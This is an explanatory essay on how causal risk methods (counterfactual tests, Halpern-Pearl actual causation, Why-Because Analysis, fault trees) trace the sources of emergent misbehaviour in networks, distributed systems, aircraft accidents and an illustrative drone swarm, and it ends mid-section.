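# Causal analysis in risk methods and the sources of emergent misbehaviour

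## Emergent misbehaviour and the search for its sources

Emergent misbehaviour is harmful behaviour of a whole system that comes from interactions among its parts and is not evident from any part alone. A computer network can become very slow while every machine on it works, and London's Millennium Bridge swayed when people were only walking across it. Risk analysis works out what can go wrong in a system and how badly, and accident investigation does similar work after the event. Emergent misbehaviour is difficult for both because they tend to look for a broken part, and there may be none, or only one too minor to account for the damage.

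Analysts can trace such outcomes to their sources with several techniques, including fault trees, Bayesian networks, diagrams of control loops, accident maps and simulation. In *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* (2021), Kaloudi and Li asked whether risk methods with a causal interpretation can find the sources of emergent misbehaviour. A method has a causal interpretation if its users read the links in its model as claims that one thing causes another, not only that the two occur together.

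Any answer depends on what one means by emergence and by a source, and the literature agrees on neither.

### Parts, interactions and feedback

A component is a part whose insides the analyst has decided not to examine. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues place components at the lowest level of interest, so what counts as a component depends on the analyst's purpose. Someone studying a swarm treats each drone as a component, while someone repairing a drone's navigation unit treats the drone as a whole system.

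Components interact when the state of one affects the state of another, either through messages or indirectly through changes to their shared surroundings. Drivers on a busy motorway use indicators and horns, but they learn much more from watching how the other cars move. Kopetz and colleagues call an indirect flow of information a "hidden channel" if the sender is unaware of it and the designers left it out of their model. An analyst who lists only the cables and messages will miss hidden channels.

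Some interactions form a feedback loop, in which a change acts back on its own source. Negative feedback damps the change and positive feedback amplifies it. Kopetz and colleagues are most interested in loops between levels. In a traffic jam, for example, the cars make up the jam, and the jam determines how fast each car can go. Philosophers call this influence of the whole on its parts downward causation. Kopetz and colleagues conjecture that emergent phenomena are likely wherever such a loop exists, though they also allow for cascades, such as avalanches, in which one change sets off many others.

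They call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if it is "of a new kind" compared with anything the parts show in isolation, and resultant otherwise. A drone swarm's weight is resultant because it is the sum of the drones' weights, but its formation is emergent because a lone drone has no formation.

### Weak and strong emergence

Many writers distinguish weak from strong emergence. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* reports the philosopher Mark Bedau's definition, on which a property of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the behaviour of the parts, but only by simulating them step by step. A property is strongly emergent, in the philosopher David Chalmers's sense, if nobody could deduce it from the laws of the parts, even in principle. A good enough simulation could therefore predict a weakly emergent failure, but no method that starts from the parts could predict a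 strongly emergent one.

Fromm, a computer scientist, proposed a finer division in 2005, sorted by the kind of feedback at work:

- Simple emergence (type I) involves no feedback from the whole to its parts and is predictable, as with the function of a clock.
- Weak emergence (type II) adds feedback from the whole to its parts, either damping, as in a flock of birds, or amplifying, as in a short-lived fad, and is predictable in principle though not in every detail.
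- Multiple emergence (type III) combines many loops, often with parts that learn or adapt, and is chaotic or unpredictable, as in stock markets and ecosystems.
- Strong emergence (type IV) produces structures that one cannot reduce to the laws of the parts even in principle, for which Fromm's examples are life and culture.

Kaloudi and Li consider only types I and II because they regard these as predictable, at least in principle. The restriction is sensible, but it would probably exclude a swarm whose drones learn from one another, as such a swarm is likely to be type III.

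Researchers define and apply these labels differently. Fromm classifies flocks as weak emergence. The computer scientist Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, uses a flock flowing around an obstacle to illustrate downward causation, which he associates with strong emergence. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) drops the need for simulation and counts as weak anything that surprises an observer at first but is easy to explain afterwards. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) acknowledges that the field has no consensus on the definitions. Bedau's version of weak emergence is the most useful of these for tracing failures, because it at least gives the analyst a next step, which is to build and run the simulation.

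### Misbehaviour in computer systems

Mogul's 2006 paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* brought the subject to people who build operating systems and networks. He observed that complex systems often behave in ways "not easily predictable from the behavior of their components", and he expected unwanted behaviour of this kind to become more common as software became larger, more interconnected and more widely spread.

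One of his examples is the Ethernet capture effect. In early Ethernet networks, computers shared a single cable. When two of them transmitted at once, both stopped and waited for a random time, and the range of possible waits doubled with each further collision. The computer that got through first went back to the shortest range for its next message. The other kept its longer range, so it was likely to wait longer after the next collision too. As a result, one machine could keep using the cable for long stretches, even though the rule was meant to share it fairly.

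Another example concerns the Border Gateway Protocol, which the networks that make up the internet use to exchange information about routes. Under a rule called route-flap damping, a router temporarily ignores any route that keeps appearing and disappearing, which stops one unstable connection from burdening all the other routers. But after a single failure, routers may try a series of alternative paths and announce each in turn. A distant router can then mistake these announcements for instability and ignore a route that works.

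Mogul's examples also include the synchronisation of routers. Many routers send updates at regular intervals, each on its own timer. If each router restarts its timer only after it has processed incoming updates, the timers can synchronise, and the whole network sends updates in bursts. Adding a single router can abruptly shift the traffic from fully unsynchronised to fully synchronised.

In all three cases the rule makes sense for a single machine, and every machine follows it. Rushby notes that Mogul's cases mostly involve poor performance or unfairness and rarely outright failure, so they are more useful for understanding how emergent misbehaviour arises than for judging how much harm it can do.

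In a review for a computer science class at Brown University, Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, questioned whether a new category is necessary. Ants have no view of the colony, but software has an architect who generally does have a view of the whole. Gomez asked how an architect's failure to foresee what the system will do differs from ordinary bad design. A classmate, James Tavares, added that the category would keep shrinking as programmers learned from earlier mistakes. This is a good objection to treating emergence as a special kind of thing, but it weakens Mogul's practical point less, because an engineer who tests each computer on the shared cable separately will never see the capture effect and will find no faulty machine to replace afterwards.

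### How correct parts fail together

Rushby, who works at the California research institute SRI International, describes two ways a system can fail even when engineers have mathematically proved its components correct.

The simpler one is a missing requirement. The engineers prove that the design has properties P, Q and R, and the system then fails because it lacks a property S that nobody wrote down. S may be hard to think of because it involves a concept that applies only to the whole system, as "collision" applies to a self-driving car but not to its brakes.

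The other is a missing interaction. Write A‖B for components A and B running together, and ⊢ for "guarantees". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Engineers prove that A and B together secure property P: A‖B ⊢ P.
2. They prove that A and C together secure property Q: A‖C ⊢ Q.
3. They connect all three. Some behaviour of C, perhaps one of its failures, disturbs the exchange between A and B in a way that nobody considered.
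4. P no longer holds: A‖B‖C ⊬ P. Yet A and B behave correctly, and so does C as far as Q is concerned.

Suppose that A is a flight computer, B a motor controller and C a camera, all on one data line. P is the property that the motor receives a fresh command in every cycle, and Q that the computer receives a picture whenever it requests one. A fault then makes the camera send every picture many times. Q still holds, but the line is full and the motor's commands arrive late. Neither proof contains a mistake, but the proof of P assumed surroundings for A and B that the faulty camera changed. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

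Deadlock is a real case with the same structure, which Kopetz and colleagues illustrate with a seat reservation system. Each process needs exclusive access to two records, the money and the seat. One type of process locks the money first, and another type locks the seat first. Any number of processes can run without trouble if they are all of the same type. When both types run together, sooner or later one process holds the money and waits for the seat while another holds the seat and waits for the money. Both then wait for ever, even though the hardware is working perfectly.

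Rushby thinks the causes of emergent misbehaviour "all come down to ignorance". Engineers may not know every requirement they will turn out to care about, every behaviour of each component, or every interaction among components. Some ignorance always remains, because analysis works on simplified models, and for some systems no accurate description is simpler than the system itself.

If he is right, "emergent" describes the state of somebody's knowledge. Traffic jams look emergent in a model where cars drive at their preferred speeds. If we add the rule that faster cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and so have to brake, the jam follows from the model and becomes resultant. Rushby thinks such failures are probably "just unexpected" rather than emergent, although he allows that treating them as a separate kind may be useful in very complicated systems. On this view, an investigator who enters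 "emergent behaviour" as the cause of an accident has recorded only that the explanation is missing.

Kopetz and colleagues want a definition that does not depend on the observer. Deadlock is still emergent by their test, even though it has been fully explained since around 1970 and students now routinely learn the remedies. But the test is not fully independent of the observer, because whether a phenomenon counts as new depends on how one describes the parts. They say that halting for ever has no counterpart in a single process, but a single process that waits for a lock nobody releases also halts for ever. Their position still has a practical advantage, which is that a failure remains emergent after somebody understands it. A definition that refers to interactions and to parts taken singly keeps that advantage without requiring surprise or novelty.

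The National Infrastructure Commission's *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems* distinguishes unexpected outcomes, which people knew were possible but underestimated the probability of, from unanticipated outcomes, which nobody had recognised as possible. Better data may correct the underestimates, but finding unrecognised possibilities requires a wider search.

### Triggers, sustaining conditions and root causes

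A contributing factor is an event or condition that helped cause the outcome, whether or not it was enough on its own. It is useful to distinguish triggers, which start a harmful process, from sustaining conditions, which keep it going after the trigger has passed.

The distinction is clearest in research on metastable failures, in which a computer system stays in a bad state after the disturbance that triggered it has ended. Bronson and colleagues introduced a framework for these failures in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). The standard example is the retry storm. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Any unanswered request is resent every four steps. The system recovers from a mild surge, but after a severe one, repeats fill the queue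 and the server uses its capacity on requests it has already answered. New requests then wait too long and produce repeats of their own, so the backlog keeps growing even though demand has returned to 30. The surge is the trigger, the cycle of delay and repetition is the sustaining condition, and the narrow margin between 30 and 35 is another contributing factor.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, accounted for about 45% of the triggers. Surges in load contributed to about 35% of the incidents, and 45% of incidents had more than one trigger. The conditions that sustained the failures varied less, and more than half of the incidents involved retries. These shares are approximate because the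 reports often lacked detail and classifying the incidents took some judgement.

Researchers disagree about which of these factors is the root cause, even for the same type of failure. Bronson and colleagues, in a passage that Brooker (2021) quotes, choose the sustaining feedback loop over the trigger, because many triggers can lead to the same failed state and removing the loop prevents more outages. Huang and colleagues say that the root cause is an emergent behaviour of the system rather than a specific bug or hardware fault, which Rushby would not regard as an answer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues examine what causes the loop. The server and its clients would each stabilise if the other behaved well, but the steps that each takes to recover can destabilise the other. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, within their model, such a destabilising cycle is necessary for a metastable failure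 but not sufficient. Whether the cycle leads to failure depends on the order in which the system handles its work, so their preferred remedy is to serve new requests before repeats.

A root cause is the factor at which an analyst stops asking for earlier causes. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, whom Kopetz and colleagues quote, explains that people looking for the cause of an accident tend to stop at events "over which we might have had some control". This is a reasonable policy for preventing the next accident, but it means that two competent analysts with different powers to change the system can name different root causes without either getting a fact wrong.

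### Searching forwards and backwards

An analyst can look for contributing factors in two directions. In forward search, as Kaloudi and Li describe it, the analyst starts from an initiating event in a component and works out the scenarios that could follow. In backward search, the analyst starts from the undesirable state and traces it back to its causes.

Forward search suits a system that has not yet failed, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and Rushby's example shows that checking pairs is not enough. Backward search avoids most of that work by following only the paths that lead to one outcome. However, somebody must first name that outcome, and this does not happen when the problem is a missing requirement.

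After an accident, investigators know the outcome but need records to trace its causes. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Kopetz and colleagues consider the crash explainable in theory, but they report that investigators still lacked conclusive evidence six years later, because no detailed record showed the exact order of events and analysts could not see the specifications of the trading algorithms.

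### A swarm of drones

An invented example, loosely based on Kaloudi and Li's scenario of false data in a drone swarm, shows how these terms fit together. Each drone broadcasts its position and holds formation by correcting towards the positions it receives from its neighbours. One drone receives a false position for itself (A). Its filter, which is meant to reject implausible readings, lets this one through because it lies within the permitted range (B). The drones happen to be bunched, so each receives signals from more neighbours than usual (C). The misled drone shifts, its neighbours correct towards it, and their corrections prompt further corrections, some of them by the drones that moved first. The drones collide, although every controller follows its specification. The letters here stand for events, not for components as in Rushby's argument. A is the trigger, B and C are further contributing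 factors, and the circle of mutual correction is the sustaining condition.

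## The counterfactual test for a cause

In the drone example, the false position (A), the permissive filter (B) and the bunching (C) all seem to have contributed to the collision. To check this, most investigators ask of each factor whether the outcome would still have occurred without it. If not, they count the factor as a cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It is a counterfactual test because it depends on what would have happened if something had been different.

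Investigators often apply the test without naming it. Ruiz-Tagle cites the official reports on two air accidents. One implies that Asiana Flight 214 would have been safe if the pilots had been adequately trained, and the other that US Air Flight 1016 would have been safe if the crew had not misjudged the weather.

A factor passes the counterfactual test for a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose drones collide only if one receives a false position, its filter is too loose to reject that position, and the drones are too closely spaced for their corrections to die out. All three factors pass, because removing any one of them would have prevented the collision. The colour of the drones' paint fails, because changing it would have made no difference. The test is harder to apply when it is unclear what else would have changed along with the missing factor, and it fails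 when another cause would have produced the same outcome.

### Lewis and the closest alternative

Nobody can observe what would have happened without some event A, but in 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to make statements about it precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his proposal, which ranks every way the world might have gone by how closely it resembles the actual world. "Without A, the drones would not have collided" is true if some world with neither A nor a collision is closer to ours than any world with a collision but no A. If A and the collision both occurred and this statement is true, the collision causally depends on A.

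In the closest world without A, history normally runs as it did until just before A, when a small departure removes A, and events then follow the usual laws. This rules out reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. Suppose the false position also triggers a warning on the operator's screen. In the closest world without the warning, the screen fails and the drones still collide, so the warning is not a cause of the collision. Lewis therefore disallows the argument that without the warning there would have been no false position, and so no collision.

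Lewis also required cause and effect to be distinct events, meaning that neither is part of the other or implies it. Saying "hello" is not a cause of saying "hello" loudly, even though the loud greeting could not have occurred without it.

Lewis later extended the account to chance, so that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less probable without it. For example, bunching might raise the probability that drones collide in gusty wind from 5% to 90% (illustrative figures). Under a strict but-for test, bunching is not a cause, because the drones could have collided anyway. Under Lewis's extended account, it is a cause, because the collision would have been much less probable without it. This version suits risk analysis better, since analysts of large systems can seldom say that an outcome was certain.

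### Mackie's INUS condition

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) examines what experts mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit.

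Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In his notation, A is an INUS condition of a result P if "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the drone example, P is the collision, A is the false position, X is the permissive filter and the bunching, and Y is every other way the swarm could collide. For Mackie, "A caused P" usually also implies that A and X were present and Y was absent.

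An investigator can make this claim even if they can't list everything in X and Y, just as a fire expert can identify a short circuit as the cause of a fire without knowing every way a house can burn. The formula fits emergent misbehaviour well because a factor can be harmless alone and still count as a cause.

### When causes duplicate each other

Suppose two drones on opposite sides of the swarm receive false positions at the same moment, and either false position would have been enough to start the collision. If one drone had received a correct position, the other would still have caused the collision. In such cases, which philosophers call overdetermination, neither false position passes the but-for test, although nothing else started the collision.

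Mackie's analysis also rejects both false positions as causes, because each belongs to the other's Y, which ought to be absent. He accepted this result, writing that if two bullets pass through a man's heart simultaneously, we would ordinarily hesitate to say that either one caused the death. Lewis likewise thought that such cases produce no clear judgement and are therefore poor tests of a theory. That may be acceptable in a study of the word "cause", but an engineer who dismissed both false positions would leave the swarm vulnerable to the next false position.

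In pre-emption, one cause acts first and prevents another from taking effect. Suppose drone 1 receives its false position a second before drone 2 does, and the swarm collides before drone 2 has reacted. If drone 1 had received a correct position, drone 2 would have caused a similar collision a second later. The false position sent to drone 1 plainly caused the crash, but it fails the but-for test.

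The usual example in philosophy has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's then passes through the place where the bottle stood. Lewis defined causation as a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, which handles cases where the backup stops early. If a second assassin lowers his gun on seeing the first one fire, the victim's death depends on the first bullet in flight, and that bullet depends on the first assassin's aim. But until the bottle breaks, Billy's rock would still shatter it if Suzy's didn't, so no such chain leads from Suzy's throw to the shattering.

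Lewis rejected a general policy of describing outcomes more exactly because it creates too many causes. The policy would count Suzy's throw as a cause, since without it the bottle would not have shattered at that very instant. But if a large dinner slows a poison down, the victim dies at a different time, so the policy would also count the dinner as a cause of death.

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) concedes that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. In his later theory, he considers whether small changes in when and how one event happens would change when and how the other happens. A slightly earlier throw by Suzy would change the shattering, while a slightly different throw by Billy would not. But a much earlier throw by Billy would change it too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the theory needs some measure of how large a change to consider.

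### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used equations to define an actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event. The analyst represents the system as a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the others. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, and the remaining equations determine how the rest of the system responds. Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

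Let M be the model and u the background circumstances. X may be one variable or several. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2(aᵐ).** There is a different value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that φ would not have happened if somebody had set X to x′ while holding W at its actual values w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
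- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2(aᵐ).

If W is empty and X is a single variable, this is the but-for test. Halpern extends that test by letting the analyst hold parts of what actually happened fixed while changing the suspected cause.

For the overdetermined collision, let F1 equal 1 if drone 1 receives a false position, F2 equal 1 if drone 2 does, and K equal 1 if the swarm collides, so K = F1 or F2. Setting F1 to 0 leaves K at 1 because F2 is still 1, and holding F2 at its actual value does not change that. Setting both to 0 prevents the collision. The pair is therefore the cause, and each false position is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He notes that such parts are often what people call causes in everyday speech.

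The pre-empted collision needs two more variables, S1 and S2, which record whether each drone's swerve actually starts the collision. The equations are:

- S1 = F1
- S2 = 1 if F2 = 1 and S1 = 0, and otherwise 0
- K = S1 or S2

In the actual event, F1, F2, S1 and K are all 1, and S2 is 0 because drone 1 got there first. If we freeze S2 at 0 and set F1 to 0, there is no collision, so the false position sent to drone 1 is a cause. If we instead set F2 to 0, S1 is still 1 and the drones collide whatever else we freeze, so the false position sent to drone 2 is neither a cause nor part of one.

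The 2001 and 2005 versions give the same result for pre-emption but a different one for overdetermination. They allow the analyst to set the variables in W to values they did not actually have, subject to further conditions. With F2 set to 0, K depends on F1, so each false position is a cause by itself.

This freedom also produces some odd results. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not fire, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death. The 2005 and 2015 versions avoid this. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival, while under the 2015 version it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision. Safety engineers face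 the same question when they decide how much credit to give a safeguard on a day when nothing threatened the system.

All these verdicts depend on the model. In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match together start a forest fire that either could have started alone. If the model only records whether the forest burns, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. If it also records whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern considers this a strength, because including those variables suggests that the analyst cares how the fire came about. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

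Halpern's definition is harder to apply in practice to a swarm, because he restricts it to models without feedback and the drones continually adjust to one another's positions. The analyst can remove the feedback loops from the model by using a separate variable for each drone's position at each moment, so that drone 1's position now affects drone 2's position a moment later. If a hundred drones each updated ten times a second, one minute of flight would need 60,000 position variables. The definition would still apply, but nobody could check a model that large by hand.

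### Degrees of responsibility

Under all these definitions a factor either is a cause or is not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a score based on the 2001 definition. A factor that is not a cause scores 0, and a cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six majority voters scores 1.

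When the collision requires A, B and C, removing any one prevents it, so k is 0 and each scores 1. When either of two false positions is enough to cause the collision, one must be removed before removing the other prevents it, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. Shapley values divide a total among the contributors, but these scores do not, since those for A, B and C add up to 3.

A ranking by this score can mislead. Suppose an attacker sends false positions to twenty drones, and any one false position would have been enough to cause the outcome. Each false position then scores 1/20, while the decision to fly that day scores 1. The attack also scores 1 if the analyst includes it as a single factor, so the ranking depends heavily on how the analyst groups events.

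Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear for an action, given what they knew. If only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one, that marksman alone is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure includes intentions, so neither is enough to determine who acted wrongly.

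### Why-Because Analysis

Ladkin's Why-Because Analysis turns the counterfactual test into a working method. Its main use, according to RVS Bielefeld, the research group behind it, is in analysing air, rail and sea accidents. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* describes the procedure:

1. List the facts that might have contributed. An accident report typically yields between 20 and 150.
2. Decide which of them make up the accident itself, such as deaths and damage.
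3. Find the immediate causes of the accident and check each with the counterfactual test.
4. Draw the facts as boxes, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.
5. Work backwards from those causes, testing each new arrow in the same way.
6. Look for gaps, such as a box with no arrow leading into it although something evidently caused it, and refine the list and the graph.

The test is strict, because a factor fails if the effect *could* still have occurred without it. Bunching in gusty wind would fail even if it made a collision far more likely, because a collision could still have happened without it. Analysts record their reasons throughout.

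The worked example is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm on 14 September 1993. The spoilers and reverse thrust did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown, and the wheel brakes became effective four seconds later still. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth embankment and burned, and a pilot and a passenger died. Four arrows from the published graph show how the test works in practice:

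| Factor | Effect | Would the effect have occurred without the factor? | Reason for keeping the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hits embankment | Pilot hits cockpit interior | Almost certainly not | Passes the test |
| Pilot hits cockpit interior | Pilot dies | No | Passes the test |
| Passenger inhales carbon monoxide | Passenger dies | Unclear | The pathologist's finding |
| Aircraft burns | Aircraft is damaged | Yes, the impact damaged it too | Burning is a kind of damage |

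The carbon monoxide is a difficult case because removing it means removing the fire, and perhaps the impact too, which leaves an imagined landing that has little in common with the real one. The fire damage is overdetermined. The chapter advises analysts to expect the test to fail in such cases and to establish the link by other means. Here it relies on the meaning of the words, since a burning aircraft is necessarily being damaged. Lewis would not have called that link causal, because one event implies the other.

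Most of the other arrows that the chapter checks pass the test, and the procedure can also expose omissions. Checking every pair among the 16 factors behind the deaths and the damage would have taken 240 tests. The chapter instead uses common sense to choose which pairs to test, and initially misses the obvious arrow from toxic carbon monoxide in the cabin to the passenger's poisoning. It recommends checking all the factors that mention the same object against each other, which would have caught this omission. In an earlier case, Ladkin and Loer's *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents* found that the official report's "probable cause" for the 1979 Chicago DC-10 accident omitted something included in the body of the report.

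RVS Bielefeld defines the finished graph as acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. An analyst of the swarm could draw each correction as a separate event, but the graph would then show the loop that sustained the process only as a long row of similar boxes.

### Where to stop

The collision with the embankment is the only factor in the Warsaw graph without an earlier cause, because the worked example stops there. The investigators went further and found that the aircraft landed about 20 knots faster than normal because the crew had received a wind shear warning and followed the flight manual. The spoilers and reverse thrust deployed late because the aircraft's design required the left landing gear to be compressed first, and the aircraft touched down too lightly to compress it. One could go on to ask why the designers chose that rule and who approved it.

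All these factors can pass the counterfactual test, so the test cannot identify one of them as the root cause. Philosophers call choosing among them causal selection. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen discussed this problem in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), when analyses of major accidents were finding that errors by operators, designers or managers had played a major role. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, he wrote that identifying causes after an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". Analysts tend to trace each branch back until they reach something abnormal but familiar. What is familiar changes with the concerns of the profession, so investigators found mostly technical faults in one period and mostly human errors in another.

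Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, describes an accident in which the search for causes has no natural stopping point. In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The only technical malfunction that contributed was in the equipment for telling friend from foe. Qureshi attributes the accident mainly to organisational factors and to how people used the technology, which an analyst who stopped at the first broken part would miss. Several inquiries with almost unlimited resources found no single culprit.

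The wording of the question settles part of the selection before the analysis begins. Mackie called the range of cases under comparison the causal field. If we ask why this swarm collided today and not yesterday, the answer may be the false position. If we ask why it collided when other swarms that received false positions did not, the answer may be the bunching, but it cannot be the false position, which is common to all the cases.

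*Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident* (Ladkin, 2005) shows the effect of changing the stopping rule. In December 1999 a commuter train near Sydney passed a failed signal with the signaller's permission and hit a stationary train ahead. Ladkin first stopped at facts specific to the people directly involved, which gave a graph of 14 factors, including the signaller's belief that the track was clear. He then added wider influences, such as pressure to run on time and the break-up of the state railway into separate bodies, which brought the total to 27. The larger graph draws attention to how the railway was organised rather than to equipment and a few people's decisions.

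Tracing causes further back risks leaving out the event that triggered the mistake. In a causal map of the same accident, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins attributed the signaller's mistake to a missing display of train positions, a lack of risk awareness and the culture of punctuality. Ladkin objected that these conditions were always present, so if they had been sufficient, the signaller would have made mistakes continuously. An event needs at least one other event among its causes, and here it was the driver's call asking for permission, which Hopkins's map omitted.

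### Is there one true account?

Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, go further and argue that a complex failure has no single true account. They criticise what they call Newtonian analysis, in which investigators assume that they can work back from effects to causes and arrive at the true story of an accident. They argue that performance in a complex system emerges from many interactions and relationships, yet people still tend to blame a component, such as a human error, when the system fails.

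The obvious reply is that emphasising some causes over others does not make the causal facts arbitrary. Lewis held that an event has many causes, all equally real, and that context only determines which are worth mentioning. If a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die, people blame the gardener and not the Queen, although the flowers would have survived if either had watered them. Some philosophers think that the truth of "X caused Y" varies with context, but they can still agree that watering would have saved the flowers. Similarly, an investigator who stresses the drones' filter does not contradict one who stresses their spacing. They would contradict each other if they disagreed about whether a stricter filter would have rejected the false position, and a test of the filter could settle that.

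Ladkin offers some evidence for this reply. His wide graph of the Glenbrook accident shared 18 factors with Hopkins's map. The two diagrams also shared 20 causal links among those factors, which was 74% of Ladkin's links and 83% of Hopkins's. Ladkin concluded that both diagrams represent the accident's causes objectively. This evidence is weakened because he worked from Hopkins's account of the accident and took the cultural factors from Hopkins's map. He also warned against generalising from one example.

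*Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (Ladkin, 2005) makes a more careful claim to objectivity, which is that different groups should reach more or less the same causal conclusions, apart from differences in how they construe the list of facts. That exception is large, because much of the disagreement about a complex failure concerns which facts belong on the list. Dekker and colleagues are right that the accident does not determine the list, and Halpern's forest fire example shows that choosing different variables can change the verdict. But it does not follow that every account is equally good. Once two analysts agree on the variables and how they affect one another, the counterfactual question has a definite answer, even if they would have to re-run the swarm to find it.

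## Fault trees and failure-mode tables

Before analysts can work out what would have happened without some factor, they have to agree on which events matter and how those events combine. A fault tree is a diagram of that agreement, starting from one unwanted outcome and branching down to the events that could produce it. According to *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga), engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, and many industries now use them. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, set out the rules and became the standard reference.

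### Building a fault tree

The analyst first chooses the top event, the outcome to explain. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific makes it too narrow to be useful. Analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only three trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch.

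The analyst then works backwards, looking for the immediate causes of each event rather than the ultimate ones. A branch ends at a basic event, which the analyst has decided not to break down further. Gates show how lower events combine to produce the event above them:

- An AND gate means that the upper event occurs only if all the lower events occur.
- An OR gate means that the upper event occurs if at least one of the lower events occurs.

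In the drone example, the top event is the collision. An AND gate joins it to the false position (A), the permissive filter (B) and the bunching (C). If a false position can come from a broken receiver (R) or a forged signal (S), an OR gate joins A to R and S.

The analyst then finds the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of basic events that together produce the top event. The analyst starts at the top and replaces each gate with its inputs. The collision requires A and B and C, and A means R or S, so the collision occurs if (R and B and C) or (S and B and C). Each bracketed group is a minimal cut set. All four basic events together would also produce a collision, but that set is not minimal because either R or S could be left out. A cut set with only one event means that a single fault can cause the top event.

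Written out like this, a fault tree is Mackie's "AX or Y" in another notation, and each minimal cut set is one sufficient combination. However, only some of the links are causal. Vesely and colleagues write that "causality never passes through an OR-gate", because the events below an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above it. For example, a false position from a broken receiver is already a false position, so it doesn't cause one. The AND gate represents the causal claim that A, B and C jointly bring about the collision.

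### Calculating the probability

Two events are independent if knowing whether one has occurred does not change the probability of the other. For independent events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the gate formulas are:

- AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is 1 minus the probability that none of the events occurs. With illustrative values of 0.004 for R and 0.006 for S, the probability of A is 1 − 0.996 × 0.994, or about 0.01. If B is 0.1 and C is 0.2, the probability of a collision is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one flight in 5,000.

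These formulas can be badly wrong when events are not independent. In an extreme case that Ruijters and Stoelinga describe, an event with probability 0.1 appears twice under an AND gate. The right answer is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.01. Independence is doubtful in the swarm too, since an attacker who knows the filter's permitted range will forge a position inside it.

The result also covers only the combinations that somebody thought of. Vesely and colleagues say that a fault tree includes only the faults its analyst finds most credible. They mock calculated failure probabilities such as 10⁻¹⁶, because a system with so low a figure will fail in some way the analyst did not consider. In one of their examples, hardware faults make a system unavailable with a probability of one in a million per month, but a five-minute monthly maintenance check makes it unavailable about a hundred times as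 often.

### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs forwards. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and adds a branch wherever a safeguard may work or fail. For the swarm, the initiating event is the false position, and the same illustrative values give three outcomes:

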